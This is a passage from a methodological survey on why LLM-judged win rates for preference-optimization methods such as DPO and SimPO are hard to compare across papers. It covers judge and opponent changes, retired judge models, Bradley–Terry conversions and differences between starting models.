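Papers often give only a model's product name. Meng and colleagues explain in a note that "GPT-4 Turbo" in their evaluation means gpt-4-1106-preview, the November 2023 version. They also list the April 2024 version as a tested model, with an LC win rate of 55.0 percent against the November version's answers. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of models it has retired or plans to retire, includes a third version, gpt-4-0125-preview, and shows that the plain name "gpt-4" stood for gpt-4-0613.

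Answer order matters because judges tend to favour one position. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) reversed the order of the two answers on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. The smallest judge tested, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32.0 percent of its verdicts, while MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger model, changed 14.7 percent. If a paper always puts the tested model's response first, this preference can raise or lower the win rate. Randomizing the order spreads the preference across both sides, and judging each pair in both orders balances it on every prompt.

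The program that reads the verdicts can also affect the score. In one experiment, Yang, Hou and Yang had two judges debate before deciding. Their program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. They did not keep the raw outputs, so they could not tell how often this happened or how much of debate's effect it explained.

### One benchmark name, different judges

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, report results under the headings AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, as Meng and colleagues do, but they used a model they call "GPT-4o-latest" as the judge for all three. They also changed the opponents to a GPT-4o model from May 2024 for AlpacaEval 2 and gpt-4-1106-preview for Arena-Hard, where that model is usually the judge rather than the opponent.

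The table below lists some results from Yang, Xu and colleagues alongside those of Meng and colleagues. Both groups started from a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama base model, but Yang, Xu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 and Meng and colleagues used Llama 3.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 LC: Meng | AlpacaEval 2 LC: Yang, Xu | Arena-Hard: Meng | Arena-Hard: Yang, Xu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.2 | 17.3 | 3.3 | 18.5 |
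| DPO | 18.2 | 25.2 | 15.9 | 28.9 |
| SimPO | 22.0 | 38.2 | 23.4 | 37.8 |

A survey that took DPO from the later paper and SimPO from the earlier one would show DPO ahead on both benchmarks, even though SimPO is ahead on both within each paper. It is impossible to say how much of the difference between the papers comes from the judge, because the opponent, the starting model and the training differ too. Someone compiling a survey can still tell from the evaluation section alone that these numbers don't belong in one column.

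The name "GPT-4o-latest" probably refers to chatgpt-4o-latest, which does not include a date, so two papers could both report it but have used different versions of the model.

### How far a change of judge moves a score

The most direct evidence comes from Yorke, who changed only the judge and kept the responses and the 500 prompts, from the hard split of Arena-Hard v2.0, fixed. For each prompt, the judge compared a response from the tested model, GPT-4.1 mini, with one from the opponent, o3-mini. It judged each pair in both orders, using Arena-Hard's usual five labels.

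Yorke turned the labels into numbers from −2 to 2 and averaged them over the two orders. A positive average counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one as a loss and zero as a tie. The overall score was the mean of these averages, rescaled from 0 to 100. This treats the five labels as equally spaced, unlike Arena-Hard's rule, but Yorke reached the same conclusions with Arena-Hard's weights.

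The main experiment used GPT-4.1 as the judge and combined three choices, which made eight set-ups:

- The judge followed either Arena-Hard's criteria or criteria that put accuracy first.
- It either reasoned before its verdict or gave only the label.
- It either did or did not receive a sentence describing the prompt as a coding-assistance task, which was true of only about half the prompts.

Yorke ran every set-up twice and the default a third time, all on one day in October 2026. Yorke used a dated snapshot of the model and set the temperature to zero, which is meant to make the output as repeatable as possible. All but four of the 17,000 calls produced a readable verdict.

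The three unchanged runs of the default set-up scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but on average 21.2 percent of prompts switched between a win, a tie and a loss from one run to another. This share is the *test-retest disagreement*. The score hardly moved because the changes went both ways. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved toward GPT-4.1 mini and 49 toward o3-mini.

The table shows what happened when Yorke changed the instructions.

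| Set-up | Change in score from default | Outcomes that differ from default (%) | Test-retest disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | None | None | 21.2 |
| Coding description | +0.47 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9 | 19.3 |
| Accuracy first, coding description | −0.35 | 28.2 | 19.3 |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6 | 5.6 |
| Label only, coding description | −3.52 | 37.7 | 7.0 |
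| Accuracy first, label only | −3.96 | 46.6 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy first, label only, coding description | −3.71 | 44.3 | 3.4 |

Some of the differences in the third column would have appeared even with the same instructions, so Yorke subtracted the average test-retest disagreement of the two set-ups in each comparison. That left 3.8 percentage points for the coding description, 6.7 for the accuracy-first criteria and 28.2 for the label-only format. The accuracy-first criteria therefore did change individual verdicts, but those changes nearly cancelled out in the score.

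The label-only format lowered the score by about four points, mainly because the share of ties rose from 18.5 to 43.5 percent. Only 4.0 percent of prompts switched from one winner to the other. The label-only instructions also left out the steps in which the judge writes its own answer and looks for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause of the drop. The label-only set-ups were also the most repeatable, which shows that a judge can give nearly the same verdicts every time and still produce a score four points away from another judge's.

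In May 2026 Yorke had also replaced GPT-4.1 with other models under the default instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by only 0.18 points, although it changed 38.3 percent of outcomes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed fewer outcomes (35.0 percent) but lowered the score by 3.97 points. Yorke also started a run with Gemini 2.5 Pro but stopped it because of its cost. On the 123 prompts that can be compared, Pro lowered the score by 2.34 points, while Flash raised it by 0.10. So even two judges from the same model family can move the score by different amounts.

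The verdicts that changed were mostly close calls. When Yorke reran the default set-up, the outcome changed for 43.4 percent of the prompts that had been exact ties, compared with about 5 percent of those with the largest margins. But a clear verdict can also be wrong. One prompt was a programming problem with three worked examples. When Yorke tested the two programs on them, GPT-4.1 mini's failed all three and o3-mini's passed all three, yet the default judge had given GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win. It reversed that verdict when Yorke repeated the run in August. The working program also won under the accuracy-first criteria and with Gemini or Claude as the judge.

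Yorke's experiment is the best evidence that changing the judge can leave a win rate almost unchanged. Changing the instructions three times and the model once moved the score by half a point or less. Yorke also scored the May run by Arena-Hard's own method and got 48.0 percent for GPT-4.1 mini, close to the benchmark's published 48.6. A compiler therefore has no reason to assume that a number is far off just because a different model judged it.

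It is hard to know which changes are harmless. Someone compiling a survey could not have predicted that, of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one would leave the score unchanged and the other would lower it by four points. That shift is about as large as SimPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3. It can also change a model's rank on a leaderboard. When Yorke placed the three unchanged default runs among 27 other models, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th, because several neighbouring models were within about two points of one another.

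The result also comes from a single pair of models, which Yorke chose because they were almost evenly matched. Changes in verdicts cancel most easily near 50 percent. Suppose a judge reverses 10 percent of outcomes at random. A model that wins half its comparisons will still win half, but one that wins 5 percent will rise to 14 percent, because it has far more losses than wins to reverse. Yorke expects fewer verdicts to change when one model is clearly better, which would reduce this effect. Still, papers on preference optimization often compare small models with GPT-4, and many of their win rates are below 25 percent.

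Other studies of judges support parts of this account but do not measure win rates. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models as judges on two kinds of task. In the first, the judges rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. In the second, they decided whether 600 answers to difficult exam questions matched the known correct answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the prompt and model in both, the rating scale in the first, and the amount of reasoning in the second.

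On average the judges did well. Their mean ratings differed from human raters' by 0.11 points on a seven-point scale, and they classified 96.5 percent of the exam answers correctly. The choice of model made the most difference. In the exam task, changing only the model altered 4.1 percent of verdicts overall, but 36.5 percent of those on the 47 answers where the judges disagreed most. Two chat responses of similar quality are probably more like those 47 answers than like the rest, since there is usually no correct answer to check them against.

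Vaugrante and Hagendorff also found that judges with similar accuracy can make different kinds of mistakes. With a short prompt, 81.3 percent of the judges' errors were wrong answers that they accepted as correct. With a long, detailed prompt, that share fell to 52.4 percent, although accuracy hardly changed. A new judge that is as accurate as the old one may therefore still give different win rates.

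Researchers who have to replace a judge usually choose a newer or larger model, but the replacement may not agree with people more often. Yang, Hou and Yang compared judges with existing labels, most of them from human raters, on four datasets. Moving from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B raised accuracy on the tricky comparisons from 46 to 62 percent. They found no statistically reliable gain from further increases in size, up to 32 billion parameters, or from any of the three updates between MiniMax-M2 and M2.7. No judge was best on all four datasets.

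Running one judge several times and taking the majority verdict didn't help much either. Five votes raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B only from 46.3 to 48.2 percent, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Repeated runs can average out the random changes that Yorke measured, but not the differences between judges.

### The retirement of the original judges

Comparing a new method with older results would be easier if authors could still use the judge that produced them. OpenAI gives these shutdown dates for models that appear often in this literature:

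| Model | Role | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | Source of the reference outputs in AlpacaEval 1 | 4 January 2024 |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | Probably the judge used by Yang, Xu and colleagues | 17 February 2026 |
| gpt-4-0314 | Source of the reference outputs in Arena-Hard v0.1 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | Default judge in AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1, and source of the reference outputs in AlpacaEval 2 | 26 March 2026 |
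| gpt-4-0613 | The model behind the plain name "gpt-4" | 23 October 2026 |

OpenAI lists gpt-4-1106-preview twice, once under 26 March and once under 23 October 2026. In *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user pointed out that the model had already stopped working in March. A list in the same thread gives October as the date for fine-tuned versions of the model, which would explain the second entry. Anyone compiling a survey should use the March date for the ordinary model.

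After these shutdowns, a new model can still be compared with gpt-4-0314 or text-davinci-003, because their reference outputs are stored as text. A judge, however, must be running to evaluate each new response. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated access after a shutdown, but most researchers will have to choose another judge.

Old results can still be compared with one another. If two papers from 2024 both used gpt-4-1106-preview with the benchmark's own prompt and scoring, the model's retirement does not make their numbers less comparable. Adding a new row to an old table is a problem because the judge will be different, even if the new responses answer the same 805 prompts and are compared with the same reference outputs.

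One solution is a *bridging run*, which scores the same stored responses under both the old and the new set-up. If the old judge has been retired, the new judge can score responses that the old one scored before the shutdown. The difference shows how much the change of judge changes the scores of those particular models. Running an old model again is less informative because it will usually produce new responses, so any difference could come from the responses or from the judge.

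### When the starting model overtakes every trained model

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) dropped Arena-Hard from the main results of *LSC-DPO* because gpt-4-1106-preview had been retired. The paper, from October 2026, proposes a version of DPO that adjusts the strength parameter $\beta$ during training. Before dropping the benchmark, they ran Arena-Hard v0.1 with a new judge, gpt-4.1, on the models that Meng and colleagues had trained from the Llama-3-8B base model and released. The opponent was still gpt-4-0314.

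| Model | Meng and colleagues, gpt-4-1106-preview as judge | Qu and colleagues, gpt-4.1 as judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.3 | 26.4 | +23.1 |
| SimPO | 23.4 | 20.1 | −3.3 |
| DPO | 15.9 | 16.3 | +0.4 |
| IPO | 17.8 | 13.4 | −4.4 |
| ORPO | 10.8 | 12.4 | +1.6 |
| KTO | 12.5 | 10.3 | −2.2 |
| SLiC-HF | 6.0 | 7.7 | +1.7 |
| CPO | 5.8 | 22.4 | +16.6 |

SimPO raised its starting model's win rate by about 20 points in the original results but lowered it by about 6 in the new ones. Qu and colleagues also tested R-DPO, which scored 14.5 percent, so all eight trained models scored below the SFT model they started from. Qu and colleagues found the same on Arena-Hard v2.0 with the same judge.

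Qu and colleagues reasonably warn that results from the new judge may not be directly comparable with earlier ones, but the judge may not be the whole explanation. Six of the seven trained models in the table moved by less than five points, about as much as Yorke's score did when the judge changed. The SFT model rose by 23 points and CPO by almost 17. If the new judge simply scored weak models higher, SLiC-HF should have risen by a similar amount, since it originally scored about the same as CPO, but it gained less than two points.

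Random inconsistency does not explain the scores either. To lift the SFT model from 3.3 to 26.4 percent, gpt-4.1 would have had to reverse about 25 percent of outcomes at random, leaving aside ties and the weights for strong preferences. The same rate would have raised DPO to about 33 percent and SimPO to about 37, but they scored 16.3 and 20.1.

A change in how often the judge uses its strong labels could explain more. Arena-Hard counts a strong preference three times, so the score can change even if every winner stays the same. The score would rise most if every loss went from strong to slight and every win from slight to strong. The ratio of wins to losses would then become nine times larger, raising 3.3 percent to about 23.5, which is still below 26.4. If both judges saw the same responses, gpt-4.1 must also have given the SFT model wins or ties on prompts where the old judge gave it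 losses.

The judge alone could have caused this. Preference optimization often changes a model's style, for example by making its answers longer. If gpt-4.1 penalized that style but otherwise gave higher scores than the old judge, the two effects could have cancelled for most of the trained models and left the SFT model with a large gain. CPO would fit this explanation if its style had stayed close to the SFT model's. But the two effects would have had to nearly cancel for six different methods. In the results of Yang, Xu and colleagues, a newer judge, GPT-4o, still scored DPO and SimPO well above the SFT model on Arena-Hard. Their judge and models were different, so this doesn't rule out the explanation, but it makes it less likely that newer judges generally penalize preference-optimized models.

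The responses may also have been different. Qu and colleagues do not report the decoding settings or the chat template, which marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. Changing the template can make a model's answers much better or worse. Llama 3 carries a particular risk because an update to its tokenizer, the program that splits text into units for the model, can sometimes lead to two start-of-text markers instead of one. However, a mistake that affected every model equally would not explain why the SFT model and CPO gained so much and the others did not.

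The SFT row could also contain a different model from the one Meng and colleagues scored. They measured 22.3 percent on Arena-Hard for Meta's chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the new figure of 26.4 is much closer to that than to 3.3. Nothing in the paper shows that this mix-up happened, and it would not explain CPO's gain, but it would be easy to check.

Having gpt-4.1 judge the original SFT responses, which first scored 3.3 percent, could settle the question. If they scored about 26 percent, the change of judge would explain the difference. If they scored about 3 percent, the cause would be in the responses, and the next step would be to compare the model files, templates and decoding settings.

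Until someone does this, a compiler should not use the new results as evidence that preference optimization makes models worse. The order of the trained models changed too. Among those in the table, CPO went from the lowest score to the highest, SimPO's lead over DPO fell from 7.5 to 3.8 points, and IPO went from 1.9 points above DPO to 2.9 below it. Mixing the two columns would be worse. Comparing the new SFT score with the original SimPO score would show a loss of 3.0 points, while comparing the original SFT score with the new SimPO score would show a gain of 16.8.

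### When a paper does not name its judge

Qu and colleagues name the judge for their Arena-Hard test and for their tests on Anthropic-HH dialogues, where they used gpt-4-0613. Their main results come from AlpacaEval 2, for which they say only that they followed the benchmark's official settings. The official judge is gpt-4-1106-preview, and they dropped Arena-Hard because that model was retired.

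Qu and colleagues may have run AlpacaEval 2 before the shutdown in March, or they may have replaced the judge and kept the other official settings. We can't tell which from the scores. They trained their own versions of the models with the recipe of Meng and colleagues, and report LC win rates of 6.8 percent for SFT and 19.2 for DPO, close to the 6.2 and 18.2 in the SimPO paper. We would expect similar scores if the judge was the same. But Yorke's result with Gemini shows that a different judge can also give almost the same score, and the two papers differ more on other methods. ORPO, for example, has 6.4 percent in one and 12.2 in the other.

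When a paper doesn't name its judge, a compiler can look for the name in the released code or ask the authors. If the judge is still unknown, the survey entry should read "judge not stated", even if the official judge seems likely. The comparison within Qu and colleagues' paper is still useful because they evaluated all their methods in the same way. Their new method scored 22.7 percent and their own SimPO model 19.7, a lead of 3.0 points. The new method would appear to lead by only 0.7 points if it were compared with the 22.0 percent that Meng and colleagues report for SimPO, and the compiler could not tell how much of the difference came from the judge.

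## Checking the reference outputs and the benchmark release

Vicuna-13B, an early open chat model, has a win rate of 70.4 percent on AlpacaEval's first leaderboard. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) gives its win rate on the second as 5.8 percent. Both leaderboards use the same 805 prompts, but the first compares models with text-davinci-003 and the second compares them with GPT-4 Turbo. The judge changed too, but most of the 65-point drop almost certainly comes from the stronger opponent.

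After tracing a win rate to its source and identifying the judge, someone compiling a survey has to find out whose answers served as the reference outputs and which release of the benchmark supplied the prompts.

### Why strong opponents push scores together

The Bradley–Terry model gives each model a single strength $s$. The chance that model $m$ beats opponent $b$ is logistic$(s_m - s_b)$, so the difference in strength equals the log-odds of winning:

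$$s_m - s_b = \ln \frac{W}{1-W},$$

where $W$ is the win rate as a fraction. The log-odds are 0 at a win rate of 50 percent, −1.4 at 20 percent and −2.9 at 5 percent.

Suppose two models differ in strength by 0.5 units. Against an opponent as strong as the weaker model, they win 50 and 62 percent of comparisons. Against an opponent 3 units stronger than that, they win 4.7 and 7.6 percent. The stronger model's lead shrinks from 12 percentage points to 3, although the difference in strength is the same. Leads measured against different opponents are therefore no more comparable than the win rates themselves.

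### Papers that changed the opponent

In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Anthropic-HH dialogues and tested it on AlpacaEval 2. Every training method had a low win rate against GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and they thought this was probably because GPT-4 Turbo is so much more capable. They therefore replaced its answers with those of their own SFT model, and the LC win rates then ranged from 73.6 to 92.2 percent. Even the lowest is above the 72.4 percent that Meng and colleagues report for SimPO on Gemma-2-9B-it, a model six times as large that was compared against GPT-4 Turbo.

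Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003, the older reference model from AlpacaEval 1. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, as in AlpacaEval 2. Their DPO model has an LC win rate of 15.0 percent. The DPO model that Meng and colleagues trained from the Mistral-7B base model has 15.1 percent, but against GPT-4 Turbo. If a survey listed both results under "AlpacaEval, LC", a model with half a billion parameters would appear to match one with seven billion.

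*Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) compares each trained model with its own starting model. It tests its method, MMPO, at four model sizes on AlpacaEval 2's prompts, and averages the LC win rates from two judges, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the highest win rate each method reached at each size.

| Model size | MMPO | DPO |
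|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 68.1 | 16.3 |
| 360 million | 67.5 | 71.8 |
| 1 billion | 67.3 | 51.5 |
| 8 billion | 63.4 | 64.5 |

Najafi and Fyshe warn that these figures are not comparable across model sizes. MMPO's 68.1 percent means that the smallest model usually beat its own weak starting model, not that it writes better answers than the largest. Numbers within a row are easy to read because 50 percent means no improvement, so DPO's 16.3 percent shows that training made the smallest model worse.

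The largest starting model is the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B that Meng and colleagues released. Training that model with DPO gives an LC win rate of 18.2 percent in the SimPO paper and 64.5 percent in Najafi and Fyshe's paper. Najafi and Fyshe also used different judges and training data and updated only part of the network, but the change of opponent is the most obvious reason for the gap.

A paper's evaluation section usually names the model that supplied the reference outputs. If it doesn't, readers can check the starting model's row in the results table. If the starting model supplied the reference outputs, its row will be missing or show a win rate of 50 percent.

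### Converting a win rate to another opponent

If strength is a single number, someone compiling a survey can calculate a model's win rate against a model it was never compared with. Suppose model $m$ wins 20 percent of comparisons with A, and B wins 30 percent of comparisons with A. The log-odds are −1.39 for $m$ and −0.85 for B, so $m$ is 0.54 weaker than B. The logistic function converts −0.54 into a win rate of about 37 percent for $m$ against B.

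The same result follows from dividing the odds:

$$\frac{W_{mB}}{1-W_{mB}} = \frac{W_{mA}}{1-W_{mA}} \Big/ \frac{W_{BA}}{1-W_{BA}}.$$

Here the odds are 1 to 4 for $m$ and 3 to 7 for B. Dividing the first by the second gives 7 to 12, which is again 37 percent.

This method can also estimate a model's win rate against its own starting model. Meng and colleagues report LC win rates against GPT-4 Turbo of 6.2 percent for the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and 18.2 percent after DPO. The formula predicts that the DPO model would beat its starting model in about 77 percent of comparisons. Najafi and Fyshe measured a lower rate, 64.5 percent, but they used a different DPO model and different judges, so their result cannot test the prediction.

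The conversion can be wrong even if the Bradley–Terry model holds on every prompt, because a benchmark reports an average over prompts. In the invented example below, $m$ does reasonably well on half the prompts and very badly on the other half, while B does equally well on both halves.

| Prompts | $m$ against A | B against A | $m$ against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 38% | 30% | 59% |
| Second half | 2% | 30% | 5% |
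| All | 20% | 30% | 32% |

Converting each half separately and then averaging gives 32 percent. Converting the two overall scores gives 37 percent, as before. Survey tables contain only overall scores, so the person compiling one cannot correct this error or tell how large it is.

### Testing the conversion on two releases of Arena-Hard

Qu and colleagues rescored the Llama-3-8B models from the SimPO paper on Arena-Hard v0.1 and also scored them on the hard split of v2.0. The judge was gpt-4.1 both times, but the opponent changed from gpt-4-0314 to o3-mini. If v2.0 were simply harder than v0.1 by a fixed amount, every model's log-odds of winning would fall by the same amount.

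| Model | v0.1 win rate | v2.0 win rate | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.4 | 9.2 | −1.3 |
| CPO | 22.4 | 7.4 | −1.3 |
| SimPO | 20.1 | 1.8 | −2.6 |
| DPO | 16.3 | 2.3 | −2.1 |
| R-DPO | 14.5 | 1.4 | −2.5 |
| IPO | 13.4 | 1.4 | −2.4 |
| ORPO | 12.4 | 1.1 | −2.5 |
| KTO | 10.3 | 0.7 | −2.8 |
| SLiC-HF | 7.7 | 0.5 | −2.8 |

The changes range from −1.3 to −2.8, so no single constant converts one release to the other. Random error is too small to explain that range. Within the 95 percent intervals that Qu and colleagues report, the SFT model's log-odds fell by at most 1.5 and SimPO's by at least 2.3.

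DPO and SimPO also switch order, with SimPO leading by 3.8 points on v0.1 and trailing by 0.5 on v2.0. Their intervals overlap on v2.0 but not on v0.1, so SimPO loses its lead on the newer release, but the results don't show that DPO is better.

Scores in the lower seven rows span 12.4 points on v0.1 but only 1.8 points on v2.0, where R-DPO and IPO are tied. If the v2.0 scores for DPO and SimPO were simply the percentage of prompts each model won, the two models' results could differ on at most 4.1 percent of the 500 prompts, or about 20.

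The prompts and the opponent changed together, so we can't tell from these results which change disrupted the conversion. Preference optimization might have hurt the models most on coding and mathematics, which make up much of v2.0's hard split. But loss of mathematical ability can't explain the pattern by itself. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO and DPO lowered mathematics accuracy from this starting model while ORPO raised it, yet ORPO's log-odds fell by 2.5, about as much as SimPO's.

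SFT and CPO, the two models with the smallest falls, are also the two whose v0.1 scores rose sharply when Qu and colleagues replaced the original judge. Something about their responses, such as length or style, may lead gpt-4.1 to score them higher in both releases.

Researchers could separate the two changes by having o3-mini answer the v0.1 prompts. If gpt-4.1 then compared the models' existing v0.1 responses with those answers, only the reference answers would differ. The opposite test, with gpt-4-0314 answering the v2.0 prompts, is no longer possible because OpenAI has shut that model down.

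### Judges whose preferences are not transitive

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that preferences are transitive, so a judge that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval's prompts by having GPT-4 Turbo compare every pair among 20 models. GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of responses twice in each order, and they counted a preference between 47.5 and 52.5 percent as a tie.

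The study looked closely at four groups of three models. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the share of prompts with non-transitive verdicts was 4.0 percent when the three models were far apart in quality and 8.5 percent when they were close. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 21 to 23 percent in every group. Most of GPT-4 Turbo's non-transitive verdicts depended on the rule for ties, and without that rule the share was at most 2.9 percent.

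Much of the non-transitivity comes from the order in which the judge sees the answers. When GPT-4 Turbo compared the three models of similar quality, its preferences for all three pairs were the same in both orders on 217 of the 805 prompts. Only one of those prompts had non-transitive verdicts, compared with 67 of the other 588. Asking the judge to reason before its verdict made its preferences more consistent across the two orders, but raised the number of non-transitive prompts from 68 to 153. Arena-Hard's judge also reasons first, so conversion may be less reliable there than on AlpacaEval, although Xu, Ruis and colleagues did not test Arena-Hard.

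Averaging over 805 prompts removes most of these contradictions. Among the 20 models, no three formed a cycle in which each beat the next overall. But when the researchers used one randomly ordered judgment per prompt, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

Smaller departures from the Bradley–Terry model remained. GPT-4 Turbo won 50 percent of comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would also win 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 percent. A four-point error matters little between models so far apart, but it could reverse the order of two similar training methods.

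Xu, Ruis and colleagues also ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each model once as the opponent. Only 20 percent of models kept the same rank in all 20 lists. On average, 61 percent kept the same rank between any two lists. These figures count a move of one place the same as a move of ten, and several models had nearly equal scores, so they don't establish large differences between the rankings. Still, because some ranks changed with the opponent, a survey shouldn't rely on the exact order of closely matched models when the comparison used a single opponent.

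One remedy is to compare every model with every other and fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the results. With length control, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964. Adding a model to a pool of 20 then takes 20 sets of comparisons. Xu, Ruis and colleagues got almost the same accuracy by choosing about five opponents close to the new model in strength.

### Which opponents separate models well

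In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of opponent, which they call the anchor. They used 22 models and all 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, which include 250 creative writing tasks as well as the hard split. Five openly available models served as judges, and each compared every pair of models on every prompt, making about 866,000 comparisons in total. The researchers then ranked the models again using only their win rates against one anchor, and repeated this with each of the 22 models as the anchor.

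Kendall's correlation measures agreement between rankings. It is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they disagree on every pair. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, which had a correlation of 0.957 with the full ranking, or 5 of the 231 pairs in a different order. The worst was o3, the strongest model in the pool, with 0.818, or 21 pairs in a different order. It was also the worst anchor for the other four judges.

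A very strong anchor wins so often that many prompts don't help distinguish the other models. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor. Averaged over all pairs of models, 45.5 percent of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61.1 percent with o3-mini, the highest share for any anchor.

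The choice of anchor affects how many prompts a benchmark needs. Suppose one model does better than another on 55 percent of the informative prompts. To detect this with 80 percent probability in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, researchers need 617 informative prompts. That takes 1,012 prompts in total with the best anchor and 1,372 with o3. Both totals are larger than the number of prompts in AlpacaEval or either release of Arena-Hard.

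These results support o3-mini as the opponent in v2.0's hard split, at least for ranking the 22 models in the study. The 8-billion-parameter models that Qu and colleagues tested are much weaker, and o3-mini nearly always beats them, just as o3 nearly always beat the larger models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that an anchor is only "mediocre" relative to the models under test, so no single opponent will suit every leaderboard.

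They found a similar pattern with 11 models on AlpacaEval, again with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Using Mixtral 8x22B as the anchor misplaced one of the 55 pairs, and using Falcon 40B, a weak model, misplaced 11. Using a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, probably the one whose answers AlpacaEval 2 uses, misplaced six.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the anchor matters about as much as the judge. For each judge, they compared the rankings from the 22 anchors with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. Depending on the judge, the best and worst anchors differed by 0.18 to 0.31 in Kendall's correlation. The best and worst of the five judges differed by 0.18 when every pair of models was compared. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the anchor's relative importance, since 22 values usually span a wider range than five. It is still good evidence that a survey should record the anchor as carefully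 as the judge.

For a paper that compares a new training method with a similar existing one, they recommend using the newly trained model as the anchor and drawing no conclusions about other pairs. If the new method is a DPO variant, for example, the DPO model's win rate would be measured against the variant's answers. This answers the paper's main question directly and avoids the squeeze, but surveys can't put the results in one column because each paper would use a different opponent. A fixed set of answers from an open model of middling strength would be more useful to surveys, because every paper could use it and small models could win a fair share of the comparisons.

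### When conversion is safe enough

Conversion can support a rough comparison if all of these conditions hold:

- The judge, the prompts and the scoring rule are the same, so that only the opponent differs.
- The same judge has compared the two opponents with each other on those prompts.
- The win rates lie between about 20 and 80 percent. An error of one point changes the log-odds by 0.04 at 50 percent and by 0.06 at 20 percent, but by 0.2 at 5 percent and 0.5 at 2 percent.
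- The conclusion would survive an error of about five points. The formula was off by four points in the GPT-4 Turbo example and by five in the invented one.

Few cross-paper comparisons of preference optimization methods meet all three conditions. Comparing Arena-Hard v0.1 results with v2.0 results fails the first. Using win rates against a paper's own SFT model fails the second, unless the paper also reports that model's win rate against the benchmark's usual opponent. Even then, the SFT model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo will often be below 10 percent, so the comparison fails the third.

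A bridging run can replace these assumptions with measurements. If only the reference outputs have changed, the compiler has one judge compare stored responses from several models with both sets of outputs, then calculates each model's change in log-odds. If the changes agree within their margins of error, their average can convert the scores of similar models. A useful check is to leave one model out of the average and see whether the conversion predicts its score.

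A release with new prompts takes more work because the stored responses answer the old ones. Each bridging model has to generate new responses with its original decoding settings, and the resulting conversion combines the effects of the prompts and the opponent.

The bridging models should also include several trained with the methods that the survey compares. Suppose a compiler had used only the SFT and CPO models to link the two releases of Arena-Hard. Their log-odds fell by almost the same amount, 1.26 and 1.28, which would have looked like strong support for a single constant. That constant predicts a v2.0 score of 6.6 percent for SimPO, which scored 1.8 percent. With all nine models, the compiler would have seen that a v0.1 score of 20 percent could correspond to anything from 1.5 to 6.6 percent on v2.0, and would have put the two releases in separate tables.

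## Separating the training method from the model, data, tuning and decoding

In a survey row such as "SimPO, Llama-3-8B, 44.7", the score depends on the whole recipe, not only on the SimPO loss function. Meng and colleagues started with Meta's chat model, sampled five responses to each training prompt, and used the ranking model PairRM to choose the best and the worst. They trained on those pairs with a learning rate and two coefficients that they had found by search, then generated the test answers at temperature 0.9. Even if two rows share a judge, reference outputs and benchmark release, the difference between their scores may come from the loss function, starting model, training data, tuning or decoding.

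### The starting model

Some recent chat models score higher before any further training than most 2024 models did after it. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a four-billion-parameter chat model, has an LC win rate of 59.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2 before further training. The best of the 36 trained Mistral and Llama models in Meng and colleagues' main results, all with seven or eight billion parameters, scores 44.7 percent.

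Qi and colleagues then trained the Qwen model with two reinforcement learning algorithms. GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that a reward model scores above the group's average, reached 77.1 percent. Their own algorithm, DPPO, also limits how far an update can shift the model's token probabilities, and it reached 80.9 percent. A survey that put this result next to SimPO's 44.7 percent would show DPPO 36.2 points ahead. The starting models, at 59.4 and 26.0 percent, account for 33.4 of those points. The other 2.8 are the difference between DPPO's gain of 21.5 points and SimPO's gain of 18.7.

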